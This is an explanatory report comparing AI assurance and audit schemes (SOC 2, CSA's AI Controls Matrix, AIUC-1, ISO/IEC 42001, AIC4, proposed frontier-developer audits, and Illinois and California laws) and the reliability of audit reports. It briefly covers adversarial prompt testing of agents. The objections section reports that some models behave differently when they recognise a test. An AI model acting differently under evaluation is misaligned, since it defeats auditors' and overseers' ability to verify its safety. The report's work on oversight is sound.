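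The matrix uses five roles, which fit the hospital example fairly well. The cloud host is the cloud service provider, the developer is the model provider, the application company is the application provider and the hospital group is the AI customer. The fifth role, the orchestrated service provider, operates between models and applications, for example by running a marketplace that routes requests to many developers' models. A host that runs such a marketplace holds at least two of these roles.

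The Cloud Security Alliance also writes separate instructions for auditors of each role. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* lists steps specific to those companies for checking the control on compliance with legal and contractual requirements. The auditor identifies the rules that apply to a developer, such as the EU AI Act, export controls on sensitive models and intellectual-property rights in training data, then reviews the licences for training datasets and the contracts with outside data suppliers. The auditor also checks that the company has a formal process for tracking changes in the law. At the hospital group, an auditor checking the same control would review quite different documents, mostly about patients' records.

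These steps consist of reading documents, which suits a control on legal compliance. Elsewhere the matrix goes further, with a control on regular penetration tests by independent parties, which it takes from the older cloud matrix. But a penetration test looks for a way into a system, and the testers may never send the model a harmful request.

A company can use the matrix without an auditor by answering a questionnaire and publishing the answers in the Alliance's public registry. It can also ask an accountant to add the controls to a SOC 2 examination, and the Alliance issued guidelines for accountants in March 2026. A customer told that a host "follows" the matrix should ask who checked its controls. Even a self-assessment would have some value in the hospital example, because the three firms would have to state which of them is responsible for updating the classifier. If the host and the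 developer each named the other, the application company could see the gap before any audit.

### AIUC-1 and the AICPA's new partnership

AIUC-1 is a standard for auditing a single AI agent, meaning a product in which a model acts on a user's behalf, rather than a company's controls in general. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) owns the standard and has a commercial interest in it because it also works on insurance for AI agents. The requirements fall into six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The society requirements cover misuse of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, which the Trust Services Criteria leave to the audited company's own commitments.

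AIUC-1 is unusual among these schemes because an accredited auditor reviews the company's controls and testers also attack the agent with hostile prompts at least every quarter. If the application company sought the certificate for its documentation assistant, the quarterly tests would cover several versions of the model instead of the single version covered by a yearly test.

These tests also treat suppliers differently from a carve-out report. A hostile prompt sent to the assistant passes through the application company's instructions, the host's classifier and the developer's model, whether or not any report covers the host's controls. The tester therefore sees the combined effect of all three firms' safeguards, but can't tell from the answer alone which safeguard stopped the prompt or whether the others were working. The tests don't cover the customer's own part, such as how carefully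 a tired doctor checks notes before signing them at the end of a shift.

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with AIUC. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports the partners' claim that it provides the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 that has already launched, but the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, reports that the certification is in a pilot phase and that the partners expect a full launch in early 2027.

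Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 seems sensible, because the first supplies evidence that controls ran for months and the second shows what the agent did under attack. Its usefulness will depend on whether the customer receives the full report. If the hospital group gets only the certificate, it will not know how many attacks succeeded before the application company made fixes. The partners' phrase "business risk" also leaves unclear how much weight the offering gives to harm that a misused agent might do to outsiders.

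### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. It must also record in a "statement of applicability" which of the 38 controls in the standard's annex it uses, and justify leaving out the others.

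Certification bodies do the audits. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year. The companion standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including their auditors' competence and the time they must spend on an audit. This fills a gap, because an auditor who has spent a career certifying factories' quality systems may not know what to ask about a retrained classifier. ISO/IEC 42006 adds no requirements for the company seeking the certificate.

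Several of the 38 controls concern testing and monitoring, and the auditor will ask for evidence that the company does both. But the auditor doesn't attack the model, and the standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate. One group of controls requires the company to divide responsibilities among itself, its suppliers, its partners and its customers, and to make sure that suppliers' work fits its approach to responsible AI. Unlike a carve-out report, the certificate doesn't list the controls that the company assumes its suppliers have, for a reader to compare with the suppliers' own reports.

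The company also chooses the certificate's scope. A host might certify its management of its model marketplace or only of its in-house assistant, and could call itself "ISO 42001 certified" on its website in either case. The hospital group should ask for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability, which would show, for example, whether the host had left out the controls on suppliers.

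### Germany's AIC4 catalogue

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published criteria for AI cloud services before any of these bodies did, releasing its AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4) in February 2021. The catalogue covers seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. An accountant examines one service against the catalogue under ISAE 3000 and can issue a Type 1 or Type 2 report.

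AIC4 assumes that the service also meets C5, the office's general catalogue for cloud security. Together they resemble a SOC 2 with added AI criteria, and they preceded the AICPA's draft by five years. For some of its criteria, C5 also lists corresponding criteria for customers, so a reader can see the customer's responsibilities next to the provider's.

Its criteria address a model's behaviour more directly than those of SOC 2. The provider must define how well the service should perform, test it against that definition, and test how well the model resists attempts to mislead it. The accountant checks that the provider did this, so the quality of the evidence depends on which tests the provider chose.

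AIC4's age limits its use, because the office published it nearly two years before ChatGPT, when a typical AI cloud service classified images or predicted demand. It handles accuracy failures well, such as an image classifier mistaking a tumour for a shadow, but offers little help when a language model accurately explains how to write malicious software. A customer who receives an AIC4 report should ask whether the office still maintains the catalogue and which edition of C5 the accountant used. The Cloud Security Alliance has mapped its matrix to AIC4, so a provider that has done the work for AIC4 can reuse much of it for the matrix.

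### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | Who sets it | What it judges | Who audits | Does anyone test the model's behaviour? | Customers and suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Services Criteria, 2017 | AICPA | Controls over one service | Licensed accountant | Only if the company's own controls or commitments call for it | Vendor risk is a criterion; the description lists assumed controls of both |
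| AICPA draft of October 2026 | AICPA | Same | Same | Same, with points of focus on monitoring and prompt manipulation | Description criteria are under separate revision |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud Security Alliance | Controls of a firm in a given role | Nobody for a self-assessment; otherwise an outside auditor | Through the company's own testing and penetration tests | Assigns each control to one or more of five roles |
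| AIUC-1 | AIUC | One AI agent | Accredited auditor, with separate testers | Yes, at least quarterly | Tests pass through suppliers' safeguards; customers' use is outside |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | An organisation's management of AI | Certification body, under ISO/IEC 42006 | By the company; the auditor checks that it happens | Company must divide responsibilities; no public list of assumed controls |
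| AIC4 | BSI | One AI cloud service | Accountant under ISAE 3000 | By the provider; the accountant checks the tests | Builds on C5, which has matching criteria for customers |

The differences matter most when a safeguard fails. Suppose the host claims that, after every update during the year, the safety classifier behind the documentation assistant missed no more than 2% of the harmful requests in a held-out test set. The claim was true in January but became false in March, when the developer's faulty threshold went live and the classifier began to miss every harmful request.

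In a SOC 2 examination under the 2017 criteria, the outcome depends on how the host worded its commitments and controls. If the host had committed to the 2% limit and listed a test after every update as a control, an auditor who picked the March update from the log would find either no test or a very poor result, though a sample might miss that update. If the host had promised only to keep transcripts confidential, the auditor would have no reason to look. The October draft would make the auditor more likely to look in that second case, since its point of focus on model monitoring might prompt questions about the classifier. Even then, the auditor could not fail the host for exceeding 2%, because neither the criteria nor the host's commitments would include that limit.

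The AI Controls Matrix would be most useful before March. The application company could ask the host and the developer to mark in it who tests updates to the classifier. A blank or conflicting answers would be a warning. Once the faulty update was live, the matrix would help detect the fault only if somebody ran the assigned test.

AIUC-1 looks like the strongest scheme for this claim, but its tests might miss the fault. The certificate would cover the application company's assistant, so in April the testers would type their hostile prompts into the assistant. The assistant's instructions and the model's own refusals would still be working, so the results might look much like those in January even though the classifier had stopped. The thief in June would bypass the assistant. To catch the fault, testers would also have to attack the host's interface directly, or the host would have to seek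 its own certificate, though AIUC-1 is a standard for agents and may not fit a host.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who visited the host in September would probably ask how it monitors its AI systems and controls changes from suppliers. If the host had found the fault by then and corrected its process, the auditor could count that in its favour, because a management system is supposed to find and correct mistakes. The host would keep its certificate, and the hospital group might never learn that the filter had been off for months. If the host had not found the fault, the auditor might notice that nobody tests suppliers' updates, but would probably not measure the classifier.

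An AIC4 examination would come closer to checking the classifier if the host included it in the definition of the AI service. The accountant would then ask for the performance criteria and the tests run after each change, and would report a missing test in March as a deviation. But if the host defined the service as the language model alone, the accountant would examine how well the model drafts text, but not the classifier in front of it.

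All of these schemes leave someone else to set the 2% limit. The application company could set it by writing the limit, and a requirement to test after every update, into its contract with the host. The host would then have a service commitment about harmful requests, which its SOC 2 auditor would have to consider if the host included it in the description of its system.

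## Audits of frontier AI developers' safety practices

A contract can require the cloud host to test every update to the safety classifier, but in the hospital example the faulty threshold came from the model developer. The developer's SOC 2 report covers only the interface through which it sells its models, so no outsider has examined how it sets, checks and ships the host's copy of the classifier. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed an audit that would cover the developer as a whole.

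The proposal has 48 authors from universities, policy institutes and organisations that test AI models, and not all of them endorse every claim in it. Some work for testing organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that would be natural candidates to do the audits.

### What the auditor would examine

The auditor would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require access to information that the developer doesn't publish. The audits would cover companies that train frontier AI, defined here as general-purpose models within a year of the best available, or that substantially extend what such models can do.

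The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harm that arises from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or help in committing self-harm. It would not cover slower social changes, such as the loss of skills among people who rely on AI.

They want auditors to examine the whole company because a finding that is accurate about one part can mislead readers about the rest. A developer may run its public assistant carefully but give an internal research model far wider permissions. An auditor may test one configuration just before the company relaxes a filter threshold, one of the small changes that the authors say can greatly alter the risk. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when software chains a model's answers into a long series of actions. A company with a well-defended public interface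 may store its model weights insecurely.

The auditor would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and who makes safety decisions. Hardware records can reveal a training run that the company did not disclose.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in the table are their own loose estimates.

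| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the reader must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers from several versions of one system, with safety classifiers on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | The company's statements are true, practice matches the documents, and there are no undisclosed systems |
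| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the systems' inner workings; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | The sampled areas are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The models' full internals; any system or decision; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, at least one auditor is honest and competent, and nobody has compromised the hardware supply |
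| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in the cryptography |

The paper recommends that every frontier AI developer start at AAL-1 and that the most advanced ones reach AAL-2 soon. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, though three of its authors work at METR. Its authors expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but called both dates uncertain.

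In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, and the authors concede that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit. A SOC 2 auditor can't rely on questioning staff alone, so if an AAL-1 report and a SOC 2 report covered the same subject, such as who can open the files that hold a model's weights, the SOC 2 report might well be the stronger evidence.

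Higher levels add monitoring between the main assessments. The authors suggest reviewing governance and safety culture every six or twelve months, and again after each release or serious incident. Automated checks would monitor settings that change daily. If a developer certified in January changed its filter threshold in March, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed the change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a flag or downgrade.

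### How it differs from a SOC 2 report

| | SOC 2, Type 2 | Proposed frontier AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scope | The company picks the system and the optional categories | A contract sets it, with the whole company as the starting point; the auditor can widen it during the work |
| What the auditor judges against | Trust Services Criteria and the company's service commitments | The company's claims and safety policies, regulations and industry best practice |
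| Who reads the result | Customers and others who understand the system, usually in confidence | Board, executives and some regulators get the full report; the public gets a summary |
| Renewal | Usually yearly | At a pace that matches each subject, up to continuous monitoring |
| Suppliers | Tested or carved out, with the assumed controls listed | The report states what the audit left out and why |
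| Customers | The description lists the controls they must run | Firms that build on the model need assessments of their own |

For someone worried about harmful requests, the biggest improvement is in the criteria an auditor can apply. A frontier AI auditor could look beyond the developer's own promises and, if the developer says nothing about harmful requests, compare that omission with what other developers do. This advantage is partly theoretical for now because, as the authors acknowledge, no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist. Without them, an auditor has to fall back on the developer's own policies, as a SOC 2 auditor relies on a company's commitments.

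Customers would get less detail from the public summary of a frontier AI audit than from a SOC 2 report, though. The SOC 2 report gives the application company a table of every control tested and every deviation. The public summary would give the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, with the auditor's attestation that the summary is fair. That may be enough for an investor, but the application company needs to know whether the auditor examined the classifier on its host's machines.

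### Whether it could complete a chain of carved-out reports

Somebody has to test each control that a carve-out report assumes, and a frontier AI audit could do this for the developer's controls. Suppose the host's description assumes that the developer tests every classifier update before releasing it. An AAL-1 audit would probably miss the fault in March, because it covers one system for a few weeks. At AAL-2, the auditor would read release checklists and escalation logs, and should notice if updates sent to hosts skip the usual tests.

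The same auditor would have no right of access to the host. It could confirm that the developer shipped a tested version, but not that the host loaded it or sent every request through it. The paper's definition of a developer excludes companies that only deploy other firms' models and companies that host a service on which customers adapt a model. The paper focuses on developers because an improvement there benefits every product built on the developer's model. It acknowledges that an audit of a company further down the chain would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model.

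The host's controls would therefore still need their own report, such as a SOC 2 with added criteria. For the two reports to fit together, the developer's auditor would need to name the hosts it considered and the controls it tested for each. Nothing in the proposal prevents that. The developer could commission a short statement for hosts alongside the public summary, or include a right to audit its hosts in their contracts.

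A public hospital group might have more influence as a buyer. The authors recommend that governments require these audits when they buy AI services, with stricter terms for health and defence. An agency that did so could require a matching report from the cloud host in the same contract.

### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers when it enacted Senate Bill 315, according to the law firm Skadden (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have broadly similar safety laws that don't require audits.

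The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally.

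Starting on the same date, or 90 days after it first qualifies, the company must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied with these duties, describes material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive a redacted copy. The company must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information.

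A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single AAL-2 audit costs about as much as the maximum fine for a first violation, so the threat of publicity may matter more to a large company than the fine.

The act covers model-hosting controls only to the extent that the developer's framework does. If the framework states that the classifier runs wherever the developer sells its model, the March failure is a deviation that the auditor should report. If the framework mentions only the developer's own interface, the auditor may have nothing to report. A host can limit its SOC 2 in the same way, by promising little, but the act at least requires the developer to write about safeguards.

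The act also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. An omitted allergy falls far outside this definition. The thief's attack in June probably does too, because a person who asks a model for malicious software is directing the attack himself.

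A cloud host that didn't train the model is not a frontier developer, so it needs no audit. This is less clear for a host that heavily retrains a model, because the act counts the computing used for the original training as well as for later changes. A company like Google, which trains its own models and also hosts Anthropic's, could need an audit as a developer, but the framework that the auditor checks covers only the company's own models. The Illinois General Assembly also set daily fines, starting in 2027, for "any person" who operates a large frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. However, only large developers have to file, so the phrase probably doesn't cover hosts.

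### California: rules for auditors

California passed two laws on the subject in September 2026, and neither requires any AI company to have an audit. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", along with procedures for suspending them, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site. The agency must consider the organizations' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes his bill in more ambitious terms, as the nation's first framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks.

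Under SB 813, nobody who develops, deploys or operates an AI system has to hire one of these organisations. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. That gives a cautious company some reason to volunteer for an audit.

A cloud host could volunteer as easily as a developer, since the law covers AI systems and models generally, and the host's assessor could examine the classifier. The agency must also try to align its criteria with existing assurance standards and let companies reuse similar audits. A host's SOC 2 report with added AI criteria might therefore partly count toward the California assessment, depending on the rules the agency writes.

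The second law, described in CalMatters' state legislation database entry *AB 1405* (2026), regulates AI auditors. The state must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that day only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits that the law covers. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules because a state board already supervises them.

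An earlier version of the California bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law only forbids them to seek or accept such a job during the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period at AAL-2 and above, so an auditor could comply with the law without meeting their standard.

AB 1405 might help the hospital group, whose purchasing staff could look up the firm that issued an unfamiliar AI certificate, but it doesn't specify which controls an auditor tests.

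### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

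The accord's commitment to internal controls could in principle extend to the controls a signatory uses when serving its models, but the reported terms include no test for classifiers or account reviews. The accord covers a host that trains no models only if the host signs. Amazon and Microsoft, which both host Claude, are not among the six signatories. The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois General Assembly allowed developers to comply through federal rules only if those rules require an independent audit at least as strict as the state's.

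Anthropic had already made a separate promise on 12 September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies, partly to verify that a slowdown in development was real. According to Krywko, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the offer.

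Embedded evaluators would probably see much of Anthropic's hosting controls where Anthropic runs the model itself, which includes Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS does not share its reviews of flagged content, so an evaluator with the same access as Anthropic's risk team would not see them. The pledges don't bind AWS or any other host.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that too few people can do the work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies by his own count, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. Brundage and colleagues agree that skills are scarce and propose accrediting auditors in tiers, recruiting academic researchers, and letting a lead auditor hire specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Because many qualified people own shares in the companies concerned, Brundage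 and colleagues would bar shareholders from leading an audit but let them take smaller roles if they disclose their holdings.

Auditors may also turn down the riskiest work for fear of lawsuits they can't afford, and the authors suggest limited legal protection for those who follow good practice. Illinois requires auditors to have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, which is a fairly easy requirement to meet. That makes it easier to find an auditor by 2028, but a firm could qualify with a couple of subcontractors. Chiodo's role-for-role rule seems too strict for a check on whether staff followed a release procedure. It's more persuasive for AAL-3 and AAL-4, where the auditor must spot what the company has hidden.

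Giving auditors deep access creates security risks. An auditor with a copy of the weights is one more target for thieves, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry secrets between them. Advocates of deep access reply that companies already show sensitive files to financial auditors and prospective buyers under strict conditions. Auditors could work on the company's premises, use monitored laptops or divide the material so that no one person sees everything. Software that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems outside live service.

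These protections can weaken the audit. The Illinois act lets a developer restrict note-taking and copying, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep enough evidence for another auditor to reproduce the main steps. Both are possible if the evidence stays at the company and a second auditor can examine it there. Under the act, the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, but that rule doesn't cover the auditor's notes.

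Chiodo also told Krywko that "these auditors need access to people, primarily." He thinks documents are the wrong thing to ask for, because an auditor with a million of them is as stuck as one with none. The proposal includes interviews with staff at every level, and embedding evaluators in the company gives them more access still. But Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", since evaluators who share an office and a social life with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. Rotating the evaluators would help, but they would leave just as they learn how the company works.

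The hardest objection is that audit methods lag behind the models. Some models change their behaviour according to who seems to be asking. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. Standards also take years to revise, while models change within months. The authors answer that an audit's goals should last while its techniques remain free to change, and that auditors should study a model's internals as well as its answers.

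That answer is convincing for much of what an auditor would check at a developer. For example, an auditor can establish from release records and interviews whether somebody tested the March threshold before shipping it, regardless of whether the model can recognise a test. But when the claim is that a model won't help build a weapon, a better audit process can't make up for a test that the model recognises.

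## How reliable the reports and their auditors are

Most of what can go wrong with an audit report can happen without a model recognising that it is being tested. Even for a control that auditors have tested for decades, such as removing a departing employee's login, a clean report can mislead for three reasons. The company may have limited the audit to its better systems, the auditor may have tested poorly, or the reader may have mistaken what kind of report it is. A careful customer can spot a narrow scope and correct its own misreading, but it has far less chance of finding out whether the auditor really opened the 25 files mentioned in the table of tests.

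### What the company leaves out

SOC 2 criteria are set externally, but Zeltser points out that the audited company decides which systems the report covers and how its controls address each criterion. He sees an incentive for the company to leave out its weakest processes and to choose an audit period that avoids a bad stretch.

Suppose the application company sells its documentation assistant as a web program and, since October, as a phone app. A new team built the app in a hurry, and nobody reviews who has access to its servers. If the company defines the audited system as only the web program, the auditor never visits the new team and the opinion can be clean. Or suppose the company discovers in May that 30 former contractors still have working accounts. It closes them and starts its next audit period in July. A report covering July to December meets the usual six-month minimum and won't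 include the problem found in May.

A provider may have honest reasons for its choice of scope and audit period, since a narrow scope costs less and a new product may need a few months before there is anything to test. The service auditor must object if the provider's description distorts the system in scope, but has much weaker grounds for insisting on a wider scope. Customers therefore have to ask which products the report omits. Those who kept last year's report can also check for a gap between the two audit periods.

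Newer schemes give vendors similar freedom. AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

### SAS 70 as a security badge

The clearest case of readers mistaking a report's purpose is SAS 70, whose reports companies displayed as evidence of security. Zeltser traces the habit to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after which listed companies needed evidence that their suppliers' controls worked, and the SAS 70 report became the default. He quotes the research firm Gartner, which called the misuse "deceptive and harmful". Chris Schellman, who had led more than 500 SAS 70 audits, said the industry was using the standard outside its purpose.

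The auditors in such cases may have done everything right. For example, a report could correctly show that a payroll processor's tax tables were sound. If a customer then cited it as proof that hackers couldn't get in, the mistake would be the customer's alone.

SOC 2 closed that gap, but people kept treating reports as badges. Once automation software had brought SOC 2 within reach of small companies, it became a box to tick on purchasing questionnaires. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an April 2026 episode of the Journal of Accountancy's podcast, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki objects to the badge because one examination may cover a single category and another all five, so it wrongly implies that both companies did the same thing.

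A law firm warns in an article on Mondaq that people who run American employee benefit plans may fail in their legal duty of prudence if they collect a vendor's SOC 2 report without evaluating it.

### "Fast and easy" examinations

In February 2026, members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group warned about the quality of SOC 2 audits in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that help companies prepare for an examination by connecting to their systems and gathering evidence automatically. The group's members welcome this automation, but they worry that some vendors promise a report within weeks or even hours and refer customers to a network of accounting firms, often small ones, that sign the opinions. The vendors reply that they make SOC 2 cheaper and easier to obtain.

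If a firm with six examiners signed 600 reports a year, each report would get a little over two working days of one person's time, which might be enough to read what the software collected but hardly enough to question it. An examiner in a hurry may also rely too heavily on interviews with the client's staff. Terry O'Brien of Schellman says that some firms' reports are all the same except for the client's logo. The people quoted work for audit firms that compete with the high-volume ones, and they complain of pressure on their fees, so they stand to gain from the warning.

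The AICPA then acted through peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm examine some of its completed work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes an alert that the AICPA sent to reviewers in May. The main sign of trouble is that different clients have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures. Another sign is a deadline too short for the work. The AICPA calls an engagement "nonconforming" if it falls materially short of professional standards.

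A reviewer who opens a single file may not notice that a firm has used the same list of risks for very different clients. A sample of 25 and a standard list of risks look reasonable for one payroll processor, but not when a hospital software company and a warehouse have the same list. Where the risk seems high, reviewers may therefore compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners with one another and with the previous year's reports. From 1 June, the AICPA's staff also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early and help them choose engagements. A firm with nonconforming work may have to revise its quality system or let an outsider examine its completed engagements.

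### The allegations against Delve

The best-known accusations concern Delve, an American company that sells compliance software. It raised $32 million in 2025 at a valuation of $300 million. According to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*, a founder said in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers. In March an anonymous author who claimed to be a former client accused it of fraud.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver alleges that the company Delve gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never happened, and produced identical reports for all of them. *Scandalo Delve* (2026), an Italian news page from Blasting News, also relays claims that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and that 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports in a leaked spreadsheet had the same text, including the grammatical errors. The page repeats the accuser's figure without checking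 it.

Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it issues no reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence consists of standard templates. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that in a video on 3 April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots.

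After the allegations, Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". Delve offered its customers a new audit by an independent auditor, a penetration test and their auditors' engagement letters, all free. Delve said it did so because customers were getting questions from their own customers, so the offer is not an admission. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, describes the allegations as unproven, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on them.

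Identical text in different reports wouldn't by itself settle whether the auditors did the tests, because auditors' letters follow standard wording, and small companies that rent the same cloud software may describe their controls in similar terms. Identical test results would be harder to explain. Delve's main defence is that the auditors alone are responsible, but that doesn't settle whether they did the tests either. Their working papers could show this, but the companies that relied on the reports don't have them.

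### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The conflict of interest in SOC 2 doesn't depend on the Delve case. The argument has five steps:

1. The audited company chooses its auditor and pays the fee.
2. It wants a clean report soon, because customers ask for one before they buy.
3. An auditor who takes longer than a rival, or reports more deviations, risks losing next year's work.
4. The customers who rely on the report didn't choose the auditor and can't see the working papers, so they can't easily reward careful work.
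5. Auditors therefore gain from testing lightly, and some of them will.

Nobody disputes the first step of this argument. The second describes many companies but not all. Sean Linton, who chairs the working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that companies that care about security regard findings as a chance to improve. The fourth step is the easiest to challenge, because a sophisticated customer can recognise a template report and reject it, so the audited company has paid for nothing. This check works only if customers read the reports, and many seem to confirm only that one has arrived.

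Cloud providers choose and pay their SOC 2 auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial statements, so the conflict can't by itself make SOC 2 reports worthless. But the PCAOB inspects audits of listed companies, and SOC 2 audits have no equivalent public inspector. Letting customers choose and pay the auditor would remove the conflict, but would bring back the separate audit visits for each customer that a single report replaced.

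Software vendors complicate the relationship between auditor and client, because an auditor may depend on one vendor for most of its clients. *SOC engagements*, an April 2026 ethics article in the Journal of Accountancy, describes contract terms that threaten an auditor's independence. Some let the vendor observe the audit or set a fixed deadline. Others bundle the examination into a package whose price the vendor controls, although the auditor is supposed to set the fee. A clause forbidding the two firms to disparage each other might keep the auditor from telling its client about a fault in the vendor's software. If safeguards can't reduce such threats enough, the auditor has to decline the work.

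RISCPoint's press release *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) claims that a growing number of audit firms own shares in the software that builds the controls they examine. Jake Nix of RISCPoint, a consulting firm, considers this a conflict of interest that no disclosure can cure. The release names no firms and gives no count, and RISCPoint sells competing services.

### AIUC-1 and its insurance business

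Under AIUC-1, too, the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The scheme's owner, AIUC, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, a critic of the scheme, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. A tougher test means fewer certificates and therefore fewer insurance customers. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

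AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money directly. This is somewhat persuasive, because a rating agency, unlike AIUC, didn't pay when a bond it had rated highly defaulted. The strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than passing to other insurers.

The founders' reply is also stronger for harm to paying customers than for harm to strangers. If the documentation assistant omits an allergy and a patient sues, the application company may claim on its policy, which gives AIUC a reason to test more thoroughly. If a thief uses the assistant's account to write malicious software, the victim is unlikely to know whom to claim against, and AIUC loses nothing.

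Zeltser also warns that some of the safety and society requirements depend on judgement, and that a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone. He advises buyers to ask what testing supported those documents.

### Accountants and AI specialists

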